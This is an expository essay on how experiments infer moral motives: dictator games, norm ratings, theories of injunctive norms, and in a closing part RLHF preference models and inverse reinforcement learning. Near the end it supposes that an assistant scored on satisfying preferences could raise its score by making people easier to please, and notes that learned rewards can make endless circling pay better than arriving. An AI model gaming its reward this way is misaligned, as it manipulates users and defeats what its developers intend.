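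In another version, the dictator still earned 6 dollars from the first option and 5 from the second, but she did not know what the other person would get. His payoffs were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, with 5 dollars from the first option and 1 from the second. She could find out at no cost by clicking a button. Someone who cares about the other person should click, because she might learn that she can take the 6 dollars without hurting him. But 44% of dictators did not click. Of the 16 dictators who had the original payoffs, only 38% chose the equal split.

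The samples were tiny, but the main result has held up. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu and colleagues, 2023) combined 33,603 decisions from experiments of this kind. About 40% of participants avoided the information, and the option of avoiding it reduced altruistic choices by 15.6 percentage points, less than half the drop that Dana and colleagues found.

Bénabou and Tirole cite an early version of this experiment as evidence that people want to think well of themselves even when they are anonymous. A dictator who does not know that she is hurting anyone can take the 6 dollars and still consider herself fair. Others don't click because they are in a hurry, don't understand the game or don't care. Exley and Kessler (2023), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, tried to separate these reasons with 4,626 participants and found that image matters, but substantially less than the usual comparison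 suggests. So a refusal to click is only moderate evidence that someone is protecting her self-image.

### Honest when it pays, fair when it pays

A person can have an excuse without being ignorant. If two moral principles conflict, she can follow whichever requires less sacrifice. Barron, Stüber and van Veldhuizen (2022), in *Moral Motive Selection in the Lying-Dictator Game*, call this motive selection.

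In an experiment in Berlin, each decision maker clicked on a box and saw a random number from 0 to 10. She then reported a number, received that many euros, and left the rest of the 10 euros to another participant. She could tell the truth, report 5 to split the money equally, report 10 to keep it all, or report 0 to give it all away. Compared with an equal split, honesty would cost her 3 euros if she saw a 2 and earn her 3 euros if she saw an 8.

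Among people who saw a number below 5, 47% split the money equally and 14% told the truth. Among those who saw a number above 5, 9% split it equally and 75% told the truth. Since the numbers were assigned at random, the two groups should have been about equally honest and fair to begin with. An observer who saw only the high-number group would conclude that people care far more about truth than equality, and one who saw only the low-number group would conclude the reverse.

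One fixed utility function can produce the same pattern, so the pattern doesn't show that these people change their principles when it benefits them financially. Suppose a woman values each euro at 1, and loses 6 if she lies and another 6 if she divides the money unequally. When she sees a 2, telling the truth is worth 2 − 6 = −4, an equal split 5 − 6 = −1, and keeping everything 10 − 12 = −2, so she splits the money equally. When she sees an 8, telling the truth is worth 8 − 6 = 2, and the other two values stay the same, so she tells the truth.

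Barron and colleagues tested whether people had changed their principles by having them play again for two other participants, with no money of their own at stake. Someone who had persuaded herself that honesty matters most should have stayed honest. But 38% of those who had seen a high number in the first game told the truth in the second, against 33% of those who had seen a low one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People also kept everything less often (27%) than in simpler games where honesty was not at stake (52%) or where there was no other participant to share with (46%). Barron and colleagues argue that stable preferences explain this better than changing principles do, because a person who can adjust her principles should find it easier to be selfish when she has two to choose between.

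The second game can detect only a lasting change, so it would miss anyone who talked themselves into one principle while their own money was at stake and dropped it a few minutes later. Still, when participants had nothing to gain, 95% either told the truth or split the money equally. Most seem to have cared about both principles, but not enough to follow the more expensive one.

### What is left when nobody is watching

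An experimenter can remove every reward, sanction and outside observer, but can't stop a person from judging herself. Bénabou and Tirole quote Adam Smith, who thought that we judge our own conduct by imagining how an impartial spectator would see it. A woman who gives money to a stranger under a double-blind procedure may therefore be protecting her self-image, as with the shredded envelopes.

An experimenter can vary how easily a participant can excuse herself for not giving to a stranger. If she gives when she knows the consequences but avoids learning them when she can, concern for the stranger does not fully explain her gift. The result is less informative if she chooses to learn the consequences and then gives, because she may care about the stranger or take pride in being someone who always checks.

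Private generosity could also be left over from past rewards and punishments. Ryan and colleagues note that behaviourists could always explain play and curiosity by some unnoticed earlier reward, and they reject this as unscientific because it can explain anything. The explanation becomes testable if it includes a prediction about how giving changes over time. A habit that depends on an expectation of punishment should weaken as a person learns that nobody will punish her, so she should give less over many private rounds. A single anonymous gift can't test this. Even a decline over many rounds would not be conclusive, since she might also get tired of giving or decide that she has done enough.

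Deci defined intrinsic motivation by something he could measure, the time people spend on an activity when they believe they are alone, have other things to do and expect no reward. A similar definition works for normative motives if it lists what the experimenter removed. A gift would count as intrinsic with respect to payment, the recipient's opinion and the experimenter's opinion if people still give it when all three are removed. This definition includes gifts made out of habit or to protect the giver's self-image. To exclude them, an experimenter has to vary the excuses available for not giving or repeat the choice many times.

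The definition concerns what sustains a motive now, which may have little to do with its origin. A man's parents may have shamed him into giving blood at eighteen. If he still gives at fifty, in a city where nobody knows him and long after he stopped fearing disapproval, the shame explains how he acquired the motive but does not make it extrinsic.

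## Predicting choices from separately measured norms

A man who still gives blood when nobody pays him or sees him may be following a norm. But if our only evidence for the norm is that he gives blood, no choice he made could disprove the explanation. If he had stayed at home, we could have said that his norm was to look after himself. Bossert and Suzumura's consistency test had the same weakness. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring the norm first, preferably by asking other people, and then using it to predict choices.

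### Paying people to guess the common view

Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, define a social norm as a shared judgement of how appropriate each available action is. If an action a earns a person m(a) and has a rating N(a) between −1 and 1, her utility is

u(a) = V(m(a)) + γN(a).

V is the value she puts on money, and γ is how much she cares about acting appropriately. Because the ratings apply to actions, two actions that produce the same division of money can have different ratings.

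To measure N, the experimenters asked 199 people to read about dictator games they would never play and to rate every action on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". They then picked one action at random and paid 5 or 10 dollars to everyone whose rating of it matched the most common one in the session. This gave raters a reason to report what they thought others would say, even if they disagreed with it.

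Of these raters, 107 read about a standard game, in which the dictator starts with 10 dollars and can give any of it away. The other 92 read about a "bully" version, in which both people start with 5 dollars and the dictator can give or take up to 5. Both games allow the same eleven final divisions, but raters judged taking more harshly than failing to give. The average rating for ending up with 8 dollars and leaving the other person 2 was −0.44 in the standard game and −0.67 in the bully version.

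### The weight at which a person switches

Suppose the dictator values each dollar at 1 and chooses between only two of the eleven actions, ending up with all 10 dollars or ending up with 5 each. In the standard game, having everything is rated −0.80 for appropriateness and an equal split 0.87. Keeping everything instead of splitting equally gains her 5 dollars but loses 1.67 points of appropriateness, so she splits the money if γ is above 5/1.67, or 2.99.

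In the bully version, the ratings are −0.90 and 0.93. The difference is now 1.83, so she leaves the money equal if γ is above 2.73. A dictator with a γ of 2.8 shares equally in this version and keeps everything in the other, although the possible payoffs are identical, so no utility function based only on outcomes can describe her choices.

### How well the ratings predicted

Krupka and Weber predicted from the ratings that more people would choose an equal split in the bully version, and that more of those who did not split equally would leave the recipient with nothing. They tested this on 106 new dictators, who moved real dollar bills between envelopes under a double-blind procedure. Both predictions were correct. The table's fitted columns are calculated from the average ratings and the weights that best fit these choices under the Boltzmann rule.

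| Recipient ends up with | Standard, observed | Standard, fitted | Bully, observed | Bully, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31% | 23% | 30% | 24% |
| 1 to 4 dollars | 46% | 48% | 28% | 40% |
| 5 dollars | 15% | 19% | 33% | 27% |
| More than 5 dollars | 8% | 10% | 9% | 10% |

The formula correctly predicts the direction of the changes but not their size. Equal splits rose by 18 percentage points between the two games, but the fitted model produces a rise of only about 7. With about 50 dictators in each game, some of that gap could be due to chance.

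The model can also explain gifts of 1 to 4 dollars only as noise. With these average ratings and a constant value for each dollar, no γ makes such a gift the best choice, because someone who cares little about the norm keeps everything and someone who cares more splits the money equally. Yet nearly half of the dictators in the standard game made such gifts. They may see the norm differently from the average rater.

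The estimated weights imply that a typical dictator would give up 5.66 dollars to take an action rated 1 instead of one rated −1. Krupka and Weber then asked whether the same weights could explain other people's experiments. In one, by Lazear, Malmendier and Weber, dictators could skip the game and collect 10 dollars without the other person ever learning about the game. With this option, average sharing fell by about half. Raters gave skipping the game −0.07, far better than the −0.82 for playing and keeping everything, although both leave the recipient with nothing. In that experiment, a typical dictator would give up an estimated 5.68 dollars for the same difference in rating, almost the same amount as before.

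In an experiment by John List, both people had 5 dollars and the dictator had another 5 to share. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* reports that when List also allowed dictators to take 1 dollar from the recipient, the peak at equal sharing disappeared, though only about 20% took the dollar. A possible reason is that people rated giving nothing less harshly when the dictator could have taken money instead, at −0.26 on average compared with −0.75 in the ordinary game.

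The weights from Krupka and Weber's own experiment correctly predicted the direction of the changes in both of these experiments, but they predicted too much fairness in List's. A separate estimate for List's experiment put the price of appropriate behaviour at only 2.67 dollars. Krupka and Weber suggest that the difference between "very appropriate" and "very inappropriate" may be worth less when less money is at stake. If so, we cannot apply a weight measured at one stake to a much larger or smaller one.

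### Do the ratings measure norms?

Raters who try to match each other could agree on something other than a norm, such as what most people do. But 83% of raters in the standard game called an equal split very appropriate, and only 15% of dictators chose it, so the ratings are not simply forecasts of behaviour. *Identifying social norms using coordination games* (Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton, 2015) found that dictators, recipients and uninvolved third parties gave similar ratings, which suggests that people do not adjust their ratings to suit their role.

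*When in Rome* (Krupka, Weber and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to tipping and punctuality, where norms are known to differ between countries. Krupka and Weber report that in an earlier version of the study, foreign-born students gave different ratings when they had to match Americans' ratings than when they had to match those of people from their home country, and that the differences fitted the known norms.

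The behaviour that the ratings are meant to explain is less well established. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* cites four other studies that did not find that dictators were more generous when the recipient already owned some of the money. These results would count against the norm account only if raters from the same populations still judged taking more harshly than not giving.

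### Waiting at red lights

An average weight hides differences between people. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2015), in *Norms Make Preferences Social*, measured each person's willingness to follow a rule with a task much like the traffic-light task in Bénabou and colleagues' study. A figure walks across a screen and stops at five red lights, each of which turns green after 5 seconds. The participant starts with 8 euros and loses 8 cents a second, so waiting at every light costs her 2 euros. The experimenters tell her the rule is to wait for green, but give no reason for it and set no penalty for breaking it.

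Among participants who were given this rule, 62.5% waited at every light. Among 48 people who were given only an explanation of when the lights would change, 12.5% did. Since waiting helps nobody, care for others and dislike of inequality can't explain it.

Six hundred people did the task, and each also played one other type of game. In the public goods game, each member of a group of four decides how many of their 50 tokens to put into a common pot. Every token in the pot pays half a token to each member, so contributing leaves the contributor with less but benefits the group. In the main version, which had 72 participants, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov grouped those who had waited longest (the rule-followers) together and those who had waited least (the rule-breakers) together, without telling them. Both kinds of group initially contributed about 58% of their tokens. By the tenth round, the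 rule-followers were contributing 64% and the rule-breakers 29%.

In randomly mixed groups, people who had waited longer did not contribute more, which suggests that rule-followers are not simply more generous. Contributions in these groups fell from about 60% to a little over 40%. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov conclude that the norm is to contribute as long as others do. Consistent with this, contributions from people who had waited longer depended more on what others had just contributed, though this was significant only at the 10% level.

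In other games, the task mainly predicted behaviour that strategy could not explain. Rule-followers returned more money in trust games and held out for higher offers in ultimatum games, but they did not send or offer more when they moved first and generosity could be strategic. In the dictator game, where giving has no strategic benefit, the rank correlation between waiting time and the gift was 0.19 among 67 dictators (p = 0.06). This is about as high as the strongest correlation Bénabou and colleagues found between any two of their moral situations. The task therefore predicts a person's generosity only weakly.

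Kimbrough and Vostroknutov initially inferred the norm of conditional contribution from people's contributions, which is what measuring norms separately is meant to avoid. They later had 205 people rate actions in these games using Krupka and Weber's method, and the ratings largely agreed with their interpretation.

They accept that people may wait at the lights to please the experimenter, and reply that wanting to meet the experimenter's demands is itself sensitivity to norms. This works well enough for predicting choices, but as an account of motives it doesn't distinguish obeying a pointless instruction from caring about what is fair.

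### When a person disagrees with society

A person can recognise a norm and think it is wrong. Bašić and Verrina (2020), in *Personal norms — and not only social norms — shape economic behavior*, therefore had participants rate each action twice, once by society's opinion and once by their own. They paid 30 cents for each social rating that matched the most common answer, but nothing for the personal ratings, which have no correct answer to match. About four weeks later, the same people came to a laboratory and played the games they had rated. If S is a person's belief about the social rating and P her personal rating, her utility is

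U(a) = V(m(a)) + γS(a) + δP(a).

One of the games shows how the two ratings can differ. A dictator has 12 euros, but the recipient receives only 60% of whatever she gives. Giving 7.50 leaves them with 4.50 each but destroys 3 euros that would be kept if she gave nothing. Two people might agree about what society would approve of and still disagree about whether equality is worth losing the 3 euros.

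Bašić and Verrina found that personal norms predicted behaviour in all four games, even after accounting for money and social norms. Adding personal norms to a model that already included the other two factors significantly improved its fit in almost every comparison. After a penalty for the extra parameter, the model with both kinds of norms was still the best in most comparisons, and in nearly all the others, the best model included personal norms but not social norms.

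Some participants knew that they would have to stand up, give their first name and read out their choices. Across the games as a whole, this increased the weight on social norms but had little effect on the weight on personal norms. Personal norms also still predicted choices well under a double-blind procedure. These results fit the distinction between extrinsic and intrinsic motives, although a personal norm can still affect choices through self-image.

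The personal ratings might instead reflect what people wanted to do anyway. Bašić and Verrina answer that participants often chose actions they had rated poorly, which would be odd if the ratings only recorded their preferences. The four-week gap also makes it less likely that participants were repeating their earlier answers to be consistent. But the experimenters did not change participants' personal norms, so the evidence that these norms cause behaviour is weaker than the evidence that they predict it.

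### Working out the norm in advance

Ratings tell us nothing about a game that nobody has rated yet. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2021), in *A Theory of Injunctive Norms*, try to derive the norm from the payoffs instead. They assume that an outcome leaves people dissatisfied to the extent that other possible outcomes would have been better for them. If u_i(x) is person i's payoff from outcome x, and the number of possible outcomes is finite, the total dissatisfaction with x is

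D(x) = Σ_i Σ_c max(u_i(c) − u_i(x), 0),

where c runs over all the possible outcomes. The most appropriate outcome is the one with the smallest total.

Suppose a dictator divides 10 dollars in whole-dollar amounts. With an equal split, each person has missed outcomes that were better by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 dollars, so each person's dissatisfaction is 15 and the total is 30. If the dictator keeps everything, her dissatisfaction is 0 and the recipient's is 55.

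The theory also predicts the shift in the ratings of List's game. With the option to take a dollar, the dictator could have ended up with 11 dollars. This adds 1 to her dissatisfaction with keeping the extra 5 and 3.5 to her dissatisfaction with sharing it equally. The recipient's dissatisfaction doesn't change, because taking would only have made him worse off. Giving nothing therefore becomes less inappropriate relative to sharing.

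But if payoffs are just money, the basic theory gives the same rating to any two actions in a game that lead to the same payoffs. So it can't explain why raters preferred the quiet exit to openly keeping everything, or why they judged taking more harshly than not giving. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov can handle the second case by giving more weight to the dissatisfaction of someone who loses money he already owned. They recognise that the theory remains testable only if such weights come from independent evidence.

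Juan-Bartroli (2025), in *On Injunctive Norms*, derives the norm from the question "What if everyone did that?" He starts from the *Homo moralis* utility function, with its Kantian weight κ, and omits the inequality terms that van Leeuwen and Alger added. Dividing that function by 1 − κ keeps a person's ranking of her options the same and gives her actual payoff plus κ/(1 − κ) times the payoff she would get if everyone did the same. The second payoff serves as N and κ/(1 − κ) as the norm weight, so a Kantian of this kind makes the same choices as someone with a norm-weighted utility function. Van Leeuwen and Alger's average κ of 0.13 corresponds to a norm weight of about 0.15.

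Juan-Bartroli tested the theory by having people rate how appropriate actions were in seven types of game. As predicted, they rated cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma as more appropriate than defecting. In dictator games, the theory predicted the effect of adding an option to take, but not that people would still favour an equal split when the dictator had done more of the work to earn the money. In public goods games, people approved of contributing even when it reduced the group's total payoff, although such contributions are inappropriate under the theory.

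Both theories also have trouble explaining Krupka and Weber's ratings of mirror-image divisions. Giving away 8 dollars out of 10 was rated 0.32 and giving away 2 was rated −0.44. Yet total dissatisfaction is 39 in both cases, and someone equally likely to be in either role would find the two divisions equally good. Raters evidently cared whether the person choosing the division was the one who ended up with less.

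Juan-Bartroli extends his theory by letting social preferences influence the ratings, which explains most of the cases where the original theory failed. The extension also restores some of the theorist's freedom that deriving the norm was supposed to remove, so it needs to be tested on new games.

### Changing only the words

Changing only the wording of a choice can change behaviour, even though a norm derived from payoffs would stay the same. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* describes experiments in which one person chose between an equal division among three people and an unequal one with a larger total. More people chose the larger total when the experimenters labelled it "more generous", and more chose the equal division when it was labelled "more fair".

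In the ultimatum game, Eriksson and colleagues found that responders were more likely to refuse an offer when refusing was called "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when it was called "reducing the proposer's payoff". The wording seems to have worked by changing what responders thought was morally right. In a prisoner's dilemma, people cooperated more when the experimenters called it "the community game" than when they called it "the Wall Street game", though the name may also change what players expect of each other.

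A measured norm can account for these effects if raters see the same words as the players. Wording is then a useful test of the theory, because it can change the ratings without changing the payoffs. If a label changed behaviour but not social ratings, personal ratings or expectations, the formula would be missing a motive.

### Acting without a utility function

A norm-weighted utility function assumes that people weigh money against appropriateness. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) argue that this assumption is unnecessary. They model a person as something like a large language model, which learns from a great deal of text to predict what comes next. The person acts by answering the question "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?"

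In the formal model, the agent starts with an observation and adds memories and thoughts one at a time, predicting or retrieving each from what came before. The agent's action then continues the whole sequence. For example, Alice is hungry, likes apples, and sees an apple and a banana. The most likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, she will probably eat the banana. The model makes these predictions without assigning a value to the apple, the banana or Bob's goodwill.

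Leibo and colleagues accept that incentives affect people. They think that people can learn to list their options, work out the consequences and choose the best, and that in some situations this is the appropriate thing to do. They claim that their theory can explain everything that utility theories explain. If so, they argue, we should prefer theirs because it is simpler.

The claim of equal explanatory power is correct in one sense. Under the Boltzmann rule, a utility function can match any learned pattern that gives every action some chance, because the logarithms of a person's choice probabilities can serve as the utilities. Conversely, a network could learn to reproduce the choices of anyone who follows the Boltzmann rule.

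But this kind of explanatory power is too easy to get to be informative, and the same is true of a pattern that we infer from the behaviour it is meant to explain. Both theories have to predict what people will do. Krupka and Weber do this with ratings from other people and two estimated weights. To predict choices from pattern completion, we would need to know what the person has learned and which memories come to her mind, or have a good substitute for both.

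Whether pattern completion is simpler depends on what we count, just as the complexity of a decision rule depended on the programming language. It needs no separate assumption about what people value, but it needs a network that has learned an enormous amount about human culture. Leibo and colleagues could fairly reply that Krupka and Weber need this knowledge too and get it from their raters. That reply is strong if we want to explain where norms and tastes come from, but eleven ratings and two weights are much simpler than a language model if we only want to predict gifts in a dictator game.

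Some experiments could still favour one theory over the other. The table compares the predictions of a utility function that depends only on money and measured ratings with the most natural predictions of pattern completion.

| Change, with the ratings held constant | Norm-weighted utility | Pattern completion |
|---|---|---|
| Following the norm costs an unfamiliar amount | Compliance falls steadily, at a rate set by weights measured earlier | Compliance may stick at familiar choices such as half |
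| People learn what others like them did | No change | Choices move towards what others did |
| People are reminded of a different role, such as parent or manager | No change | Choices move towards what people expect of that role |

Evidence on the first row is mixed. Most of Andreoni and Miller's students responded consistently to unusual prices of giving. A utility function predicts this consistency, while pattern completion does not obviously require it. But many of them split equally at every price, which a learned habit would also produce.

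The second row counts against the simplest norm-weighted function. Krupka and Weber accept that people are influenced by what others do as well as by what others approve of. They could add terms for typical behaviour and for the person's role, and the new function would still be testable if they measured both beforehand. But with enough such terms, it would become hard to distinguish from a theory in which people do what someone like them would do.

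A direct comparison would have to fix both theories before anyone plays a new game. One forecast would come from new norm ratings and the weights estimated in older experiments. The other would come from a particular language model with fixed instructions and no account of the new game in its training data. Even if the language model predicted the choices better, people might still be weighing money against norms, because a network can learn to predict such choices without reproducing how people make them.

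## What this means for AI systems that infer human values

Developers who want a language model to act on people's values, and not only predict their choices, often infer a reward function by asking people to compare examples of the model's behaviour. They call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

In the simplest case, a rater reads two replies to the same question, A and B, and picks the better one. The learning program gives each reply a reward R and assumes that she picks A with probability

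1/(1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))).

This is the Boltzmann rule for two options, with β equal to 1. If raters pick A over B 73% of the time, A's reward must be about 1 higher than B's. The program adjusts the reward function to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The developers then train the model to write replies that get high rewards.

The rule allows for noise in a rater's answers but does not account for her reasons. She may pick the politer reply because she likes politeness, because the instructions told her to, or because her employer checks her ratings. All three reasons lead to the same reward function.

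### What a comparison measures

Raters sometimes compare longer stretches of behaviour, such as two clips of a delivery van driving through a town. The program then needs a rule for how people judge a whole clip, usually that they add up the rewards in it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argued that people instead judge a clip by its regret, which is how far the van's decisions fell short of the best ones it could have made.

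Suppose a van gets a reward of −1 for every move until it reaches its destination. In one clip it makes two moves towards the destination, and in the other it makes two moves away. The rewards in each clip total −2, so a rater who judges by total reward has no preference. But the van that moved away wasted two moves and needs two more to get back, so its regret is 4. A rater who judges by regret picks the clip of the van moving towards its destination 98% of the time.

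An observer who wrongly assumes that she adds up rewards has to explain the 98% by the value she places on each move. He might conclude that a move towards the destination is worth 0 to her and a move away is worth −2. An observer who assumes that her answers reflect regret can explain the same answers with every move worth −1.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) found in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that this mistake often does little damage. The wrong function is the true one after potential shaping, so the same routes are best under both unless the environment changes, as with the broken button. Estimation errors can also matter if the van can drive in circles. If the estimated rewards around a block add up to slightly more than zero, circling it forever scores higher than arriving.

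Even when raters do add up rewards, their comparisons leave out some information about those rewards. Adding 2 to the reward for every move doesn't change any comparison between clips of equal length. But if a van used to lose 1 for each move, it now gains 1, so it gets the most reward by never arriving.

Knox and colleagues' 2022 paper also describes a gamble with equal chances of winning a prize and losing 10. The agent can decline and get 0, and should gamble only if the prize is above 10. A rater who always picks the higher sum ranks winning above declining and declining above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11, so the agent can't learn from her answers whether to gamble. A rater who judges the decision would prefer even a lost gamble to declining when the prize is 11, and would prefer declining to even a won gamble when it is 9.

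To see which rule people follow, Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 people who had learned what each event in the van's world was worth. The regret rule gave the rater's answer a probability of 57% on average (a geometric mean), compared with 54% for the summing rule and 50% for guessing. Regret fits better, but neither rule fits well. With enough comparisons, both rules led to near-optimal driving.

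Later work suggests that people don't have one fixed rule. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught participants the rewards and then tried to change how they compared clips. Some participants saw each clip's total reward or regret on the screen, some learned to calculate one of them, and some answered a differently worded question. Each method significantly shifted answers towards at least one of the target rules. Training people to add up rewards still had an effect in a new game, but training them to use regret did not, perhaps because it had tired them.

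Developers can use this to make raters' answers fit the rule their program assumes. Two sets of ratings can also differ even when the raters value the same things. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which people changed their answers when they believed they were training an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest treating ratings as survey responses, which depend on how the questions are asked.

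Most raters of language models compare single replies, where the rules largely agree. The difference between the rules matters more when raters judge unfinished reasoning or long tasks. In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue that people judge an unfinished argument by where they expect it to lead and what the writer could have done instead. Their regret-based training method improved results on mathematical reasoning and on human preference data. This is only indirect evidence about how raters judge, since a training method can work better for other reasons.

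The regret rule is also demanding, because raters must know how well the best alternative would have turned out. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a compromise in which raters only have to foresee what follows from the behaviour they are watching. The paper notes that most existing work still assumes people add up rewards.

### A thousand stops or three

Collecting more comparisons reduces the effect of noise. It does not help to choose between explanations that predict the same answers.

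A driver who always stops at red lights with cameras may respect the rule, or may only want to avoid fines. If both explanations predict these stops with certainty, observing even a thousand of them does not change the relative odds of the two explanations.

Now suppose he drives through a district without cameras. If he respects the rule, he stops at a red light there with probability 0.95, and if he is avoiding fines, with probability 0.2. Each stop multiplies the odds in favour of respect by 0.95/0.2, or 4.75, so three stops multiply them by about 107. If we had at first thought avoiding fines ten times as likely as respect, we would now think respect about eleven times as likely. If he failed to stop once, that would multiply the odds in favour of avoiding fines by 16.

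These three stops only favour respect over the one rival we considered. He might also be trying to avoid accidents.

| Explanation | Camera | No camera, busy crossing | No camera, empty crossing at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respects the rule | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Avoids fines | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Avoids fines and accidents | 1 | 0.95 | 0.2 |

If all three stops were at busy crossings, they don't help us tell whether he stopped out of respect for the rule or fear of accidents. To separate the two motives, we need to watch him at an empty crossing.

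The figure of 107 also depends on the stops being independent. If his mother was in the car all three times, we learn little more from three stops than from one. The figure also holds only if he believes there is no camera, since a driver who suspects a hidden one will stop to avoid a fine.

### What records leave open

An assistant that learns from a person's messages, diaries or purchases often has records that fit more than one account of what she values. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) proves that this limits how well the assistant can act for her. If her records would look the same whichever of two actions she preferred, an assistant that relies only on those records must choose each action with the same probability in both cases. Its probabilities of choosing correctly in the two cases therefore add up to at most 1, so in at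 least one case it is wrong at least half the time, however long the records are.

Alpay and Alpay give the example of a diarist who enjoys the company of church members but has not settled whether to be baptised. Another hundred entries about pleasant dinners would not reveal the answer if the diarist would write the same entries either way. They present the result as a restricted version of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, and the proof is elementary. They say that a reliable statement from the person, an intervention, or a justified assumption about which preferences are possible could help.

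Passive records can still be informative if they happen to include the necessary variation. A log of the driver's trips might include lights with and without cameras, but he chose those trips himself. If he takes the roads without cameras mainly when he is late, the log will make him look less respectful of the rule than he usually is. Assigning his routes at random would avoid this problem.

### Choosing what to ask

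An observer who can choose which tasks a person faces needs surprisingly few of them to infer her values. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide a person's reward into a known part that belongs to the task, such as getting coffee, and an unknown part that she brings to every task, such as concern for her health or for moral and legal rules. The observer needs more than one task to learn the unknown part, but a series of well-chosen tasks is enough.

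Their method is a binary search. Suppose being in a certain place is worth an unknown amount between −1 and 1 to her, and she can either stay there or move permanently to another place worth 0. If she stays, the amount is at least 0. The observer then penalises staying by 0.5. If she now leaves, the amount is between 0 and 0.5, so he tries 0.25 next. Each task halves the range, and ten tasks shrink its width from 2 to about 0.002. He can test many places in the same task, so a larger world does not require more tasks.

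The method assumes that the person being observed always makes the best choice, so a single mistake could make the observer permanently rule out the true value. It also assumes that adding a reward or penalty doesn't change the unknown part of her utility function. This assumption, called the exclusion restriction, seems to have failed when day-care centres in Haifa fined parents for being late. Amin and colleagues point out that a similar proof works if the observer changes only the outcomes of actions and leaves the task rewards as they are.

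Most observers can't create whatever situation they like. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers an experimenter with a limited list of environments and a small budget. The experimenter should pick the environments that rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. For the driver, one empty crossing without a camera would rule out more reward functions than any number of extra trips past cameras.

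Amin and colleagues also study a system that cannot choose its tasks. It proposes what to do, and the person corrects it whenever its proposal is worse than her own choice by more than a set amount. They prove an upper limit on the number of corrections, and this limit grows roughly with the square of the number of features in the reward function. The system may never identify that function, but it will eventually act well on the tasks it is given.

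This is a more realistic goal for most assistants, but the limit doesn't restrict when the mistakes happen or how bad they are. A system could copy its user perfectly for a year because every task was the same, then make its first serious mistake on the first unfamiliar one. If people check the system's proposals before it acts, the mistake may waste only a few minutes of their time, but a car that acts before anyone checks could kill someone.

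### Learning what others value from varied choices

In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) used varied situations to study how people infer each other's motives. In each round, a participant chose one of two divisions of money between herself and another person. The experimenters drew every payoff at random from 1 to 5, which allows 625 different games. Another participant predicted her choice and then saw it.

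The random payoffs help separate care for the other person from dislike of inequality, which can lead to the same choice in an ordinary dictator game. Suppose someone can choose 3 for each person, or 3 for herself and 5 for the other. If she cares about the other person's payoff, she prefers the second option, and if she mainly dislikes inequality, she prefers the equal split. Choosing 3 for herself and 1 for the other over 3 each suggests spite or a wish to be ahead.

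In Stanley and colleagues' model, an observer starts with a probability for each possible combination of weights on the chooser's own payoff, the other person's payoff, being behind the other person and being ahead. After each choice, the observer raises the probability of the combinations that made that choice likely. This is the same calculation as with the driver, but with a continuous range of explanations instead of two. The model matched participants' predictions better than non-Bayesian models and over 15,000 models that sorted people into types.

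Most choosers put some positive weight on a stranger's payoff but about nine times as much on their own. They disliked being ahead more than being behind, which is the reverse of what Fehr and Schmidt assume. Antisocial preferences were more common than earlier estimates suggested. When participants first predicted other people's choices, they allowed for self-interest but expected others to mind being behind more than being ahead. An AI system that learned to interpret people by copying how they interpret each other would start with the same error.

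Stanley and colleagues compared 526 utility functions, but they deliberately considered only outcome-based motives. Someone who follows a norm of equal sharing would appear in their results as someone who dislikes inequality. An AI assistant could make the same mistake if it varied only the payoffs it offered a person, however many random payoffs it tried. To find the norm, it would have to vary something else, such as the wording or who had earned the money.

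### Limits on experimenting with people

A very informative test of the driver would be to switch off the cameras, tell him so, and see whether he stops, but this could get someone killed. The situations that best reveal a person's motives are often ones in which acting on the worse motive does harm.

Consent creates a further difficulty, because a driver who knows that researchers are recording his stops is again being watched. Deci avoided this only by timing people secretly. Chen and Schonger's shredder and double-blind procedures don't require such deception, but they show only how common a motive is in a group, so an assistant can't use them to find out which motive its own user has.

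People could agree to occasional tests without knowing when they will happen. This is more honest than secret testing, though some people would probably behave better all the time. Hypothetical questions are safer still, but Bénabou and colleagues' results suggest that they are unreliable when a person's own money is at stake.

Tests can also change the preferences they are meant to measure, as the fine in Haifa may have done. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from their reasons and values. If so, asking someone to choose may help create the preference that her answer appears to reveal. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could compare participants' answers with the rewards they had taught them, but there is no such benchmark for what people value in their own lives.

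This matters more for an assistant with millions of users than for a laboratory study that ends after an hour. If developers score the assistant by how well it satisfies preferences, it can also raise its score by making people easier to please. It would be safer to ask permission before varying anything important, make small, reversible changes, and accept that some motives will remain unknown.

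### Should a system promote every motive it identifies?

Suppose a series of well-designed tests shows that a woman is spiteful. She reliably chooses payoffs of 3 for herself and 1 for a stranger over 3 for each, and she will even give up money to make strangers poorer when they already have less than she does. A system that maximised her utility function would look for ways to harm people at little expense to her. The function predicts her behaviour and describes her motives correctly, but this is no reason to help her act on them.

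A designer could make the system ignore any satisfaction that a person gets from someone else's loss, but it would then also ignore the motive that makes people stand up to unfair treatment. People who reject an unfair offer in the ultimatum game give up money to make someone else poorer, as spiteful people do, but most of us would find the rejection easier to defend than spite. To treat the two differently, the system needs a standard for which grievances are reasonable.

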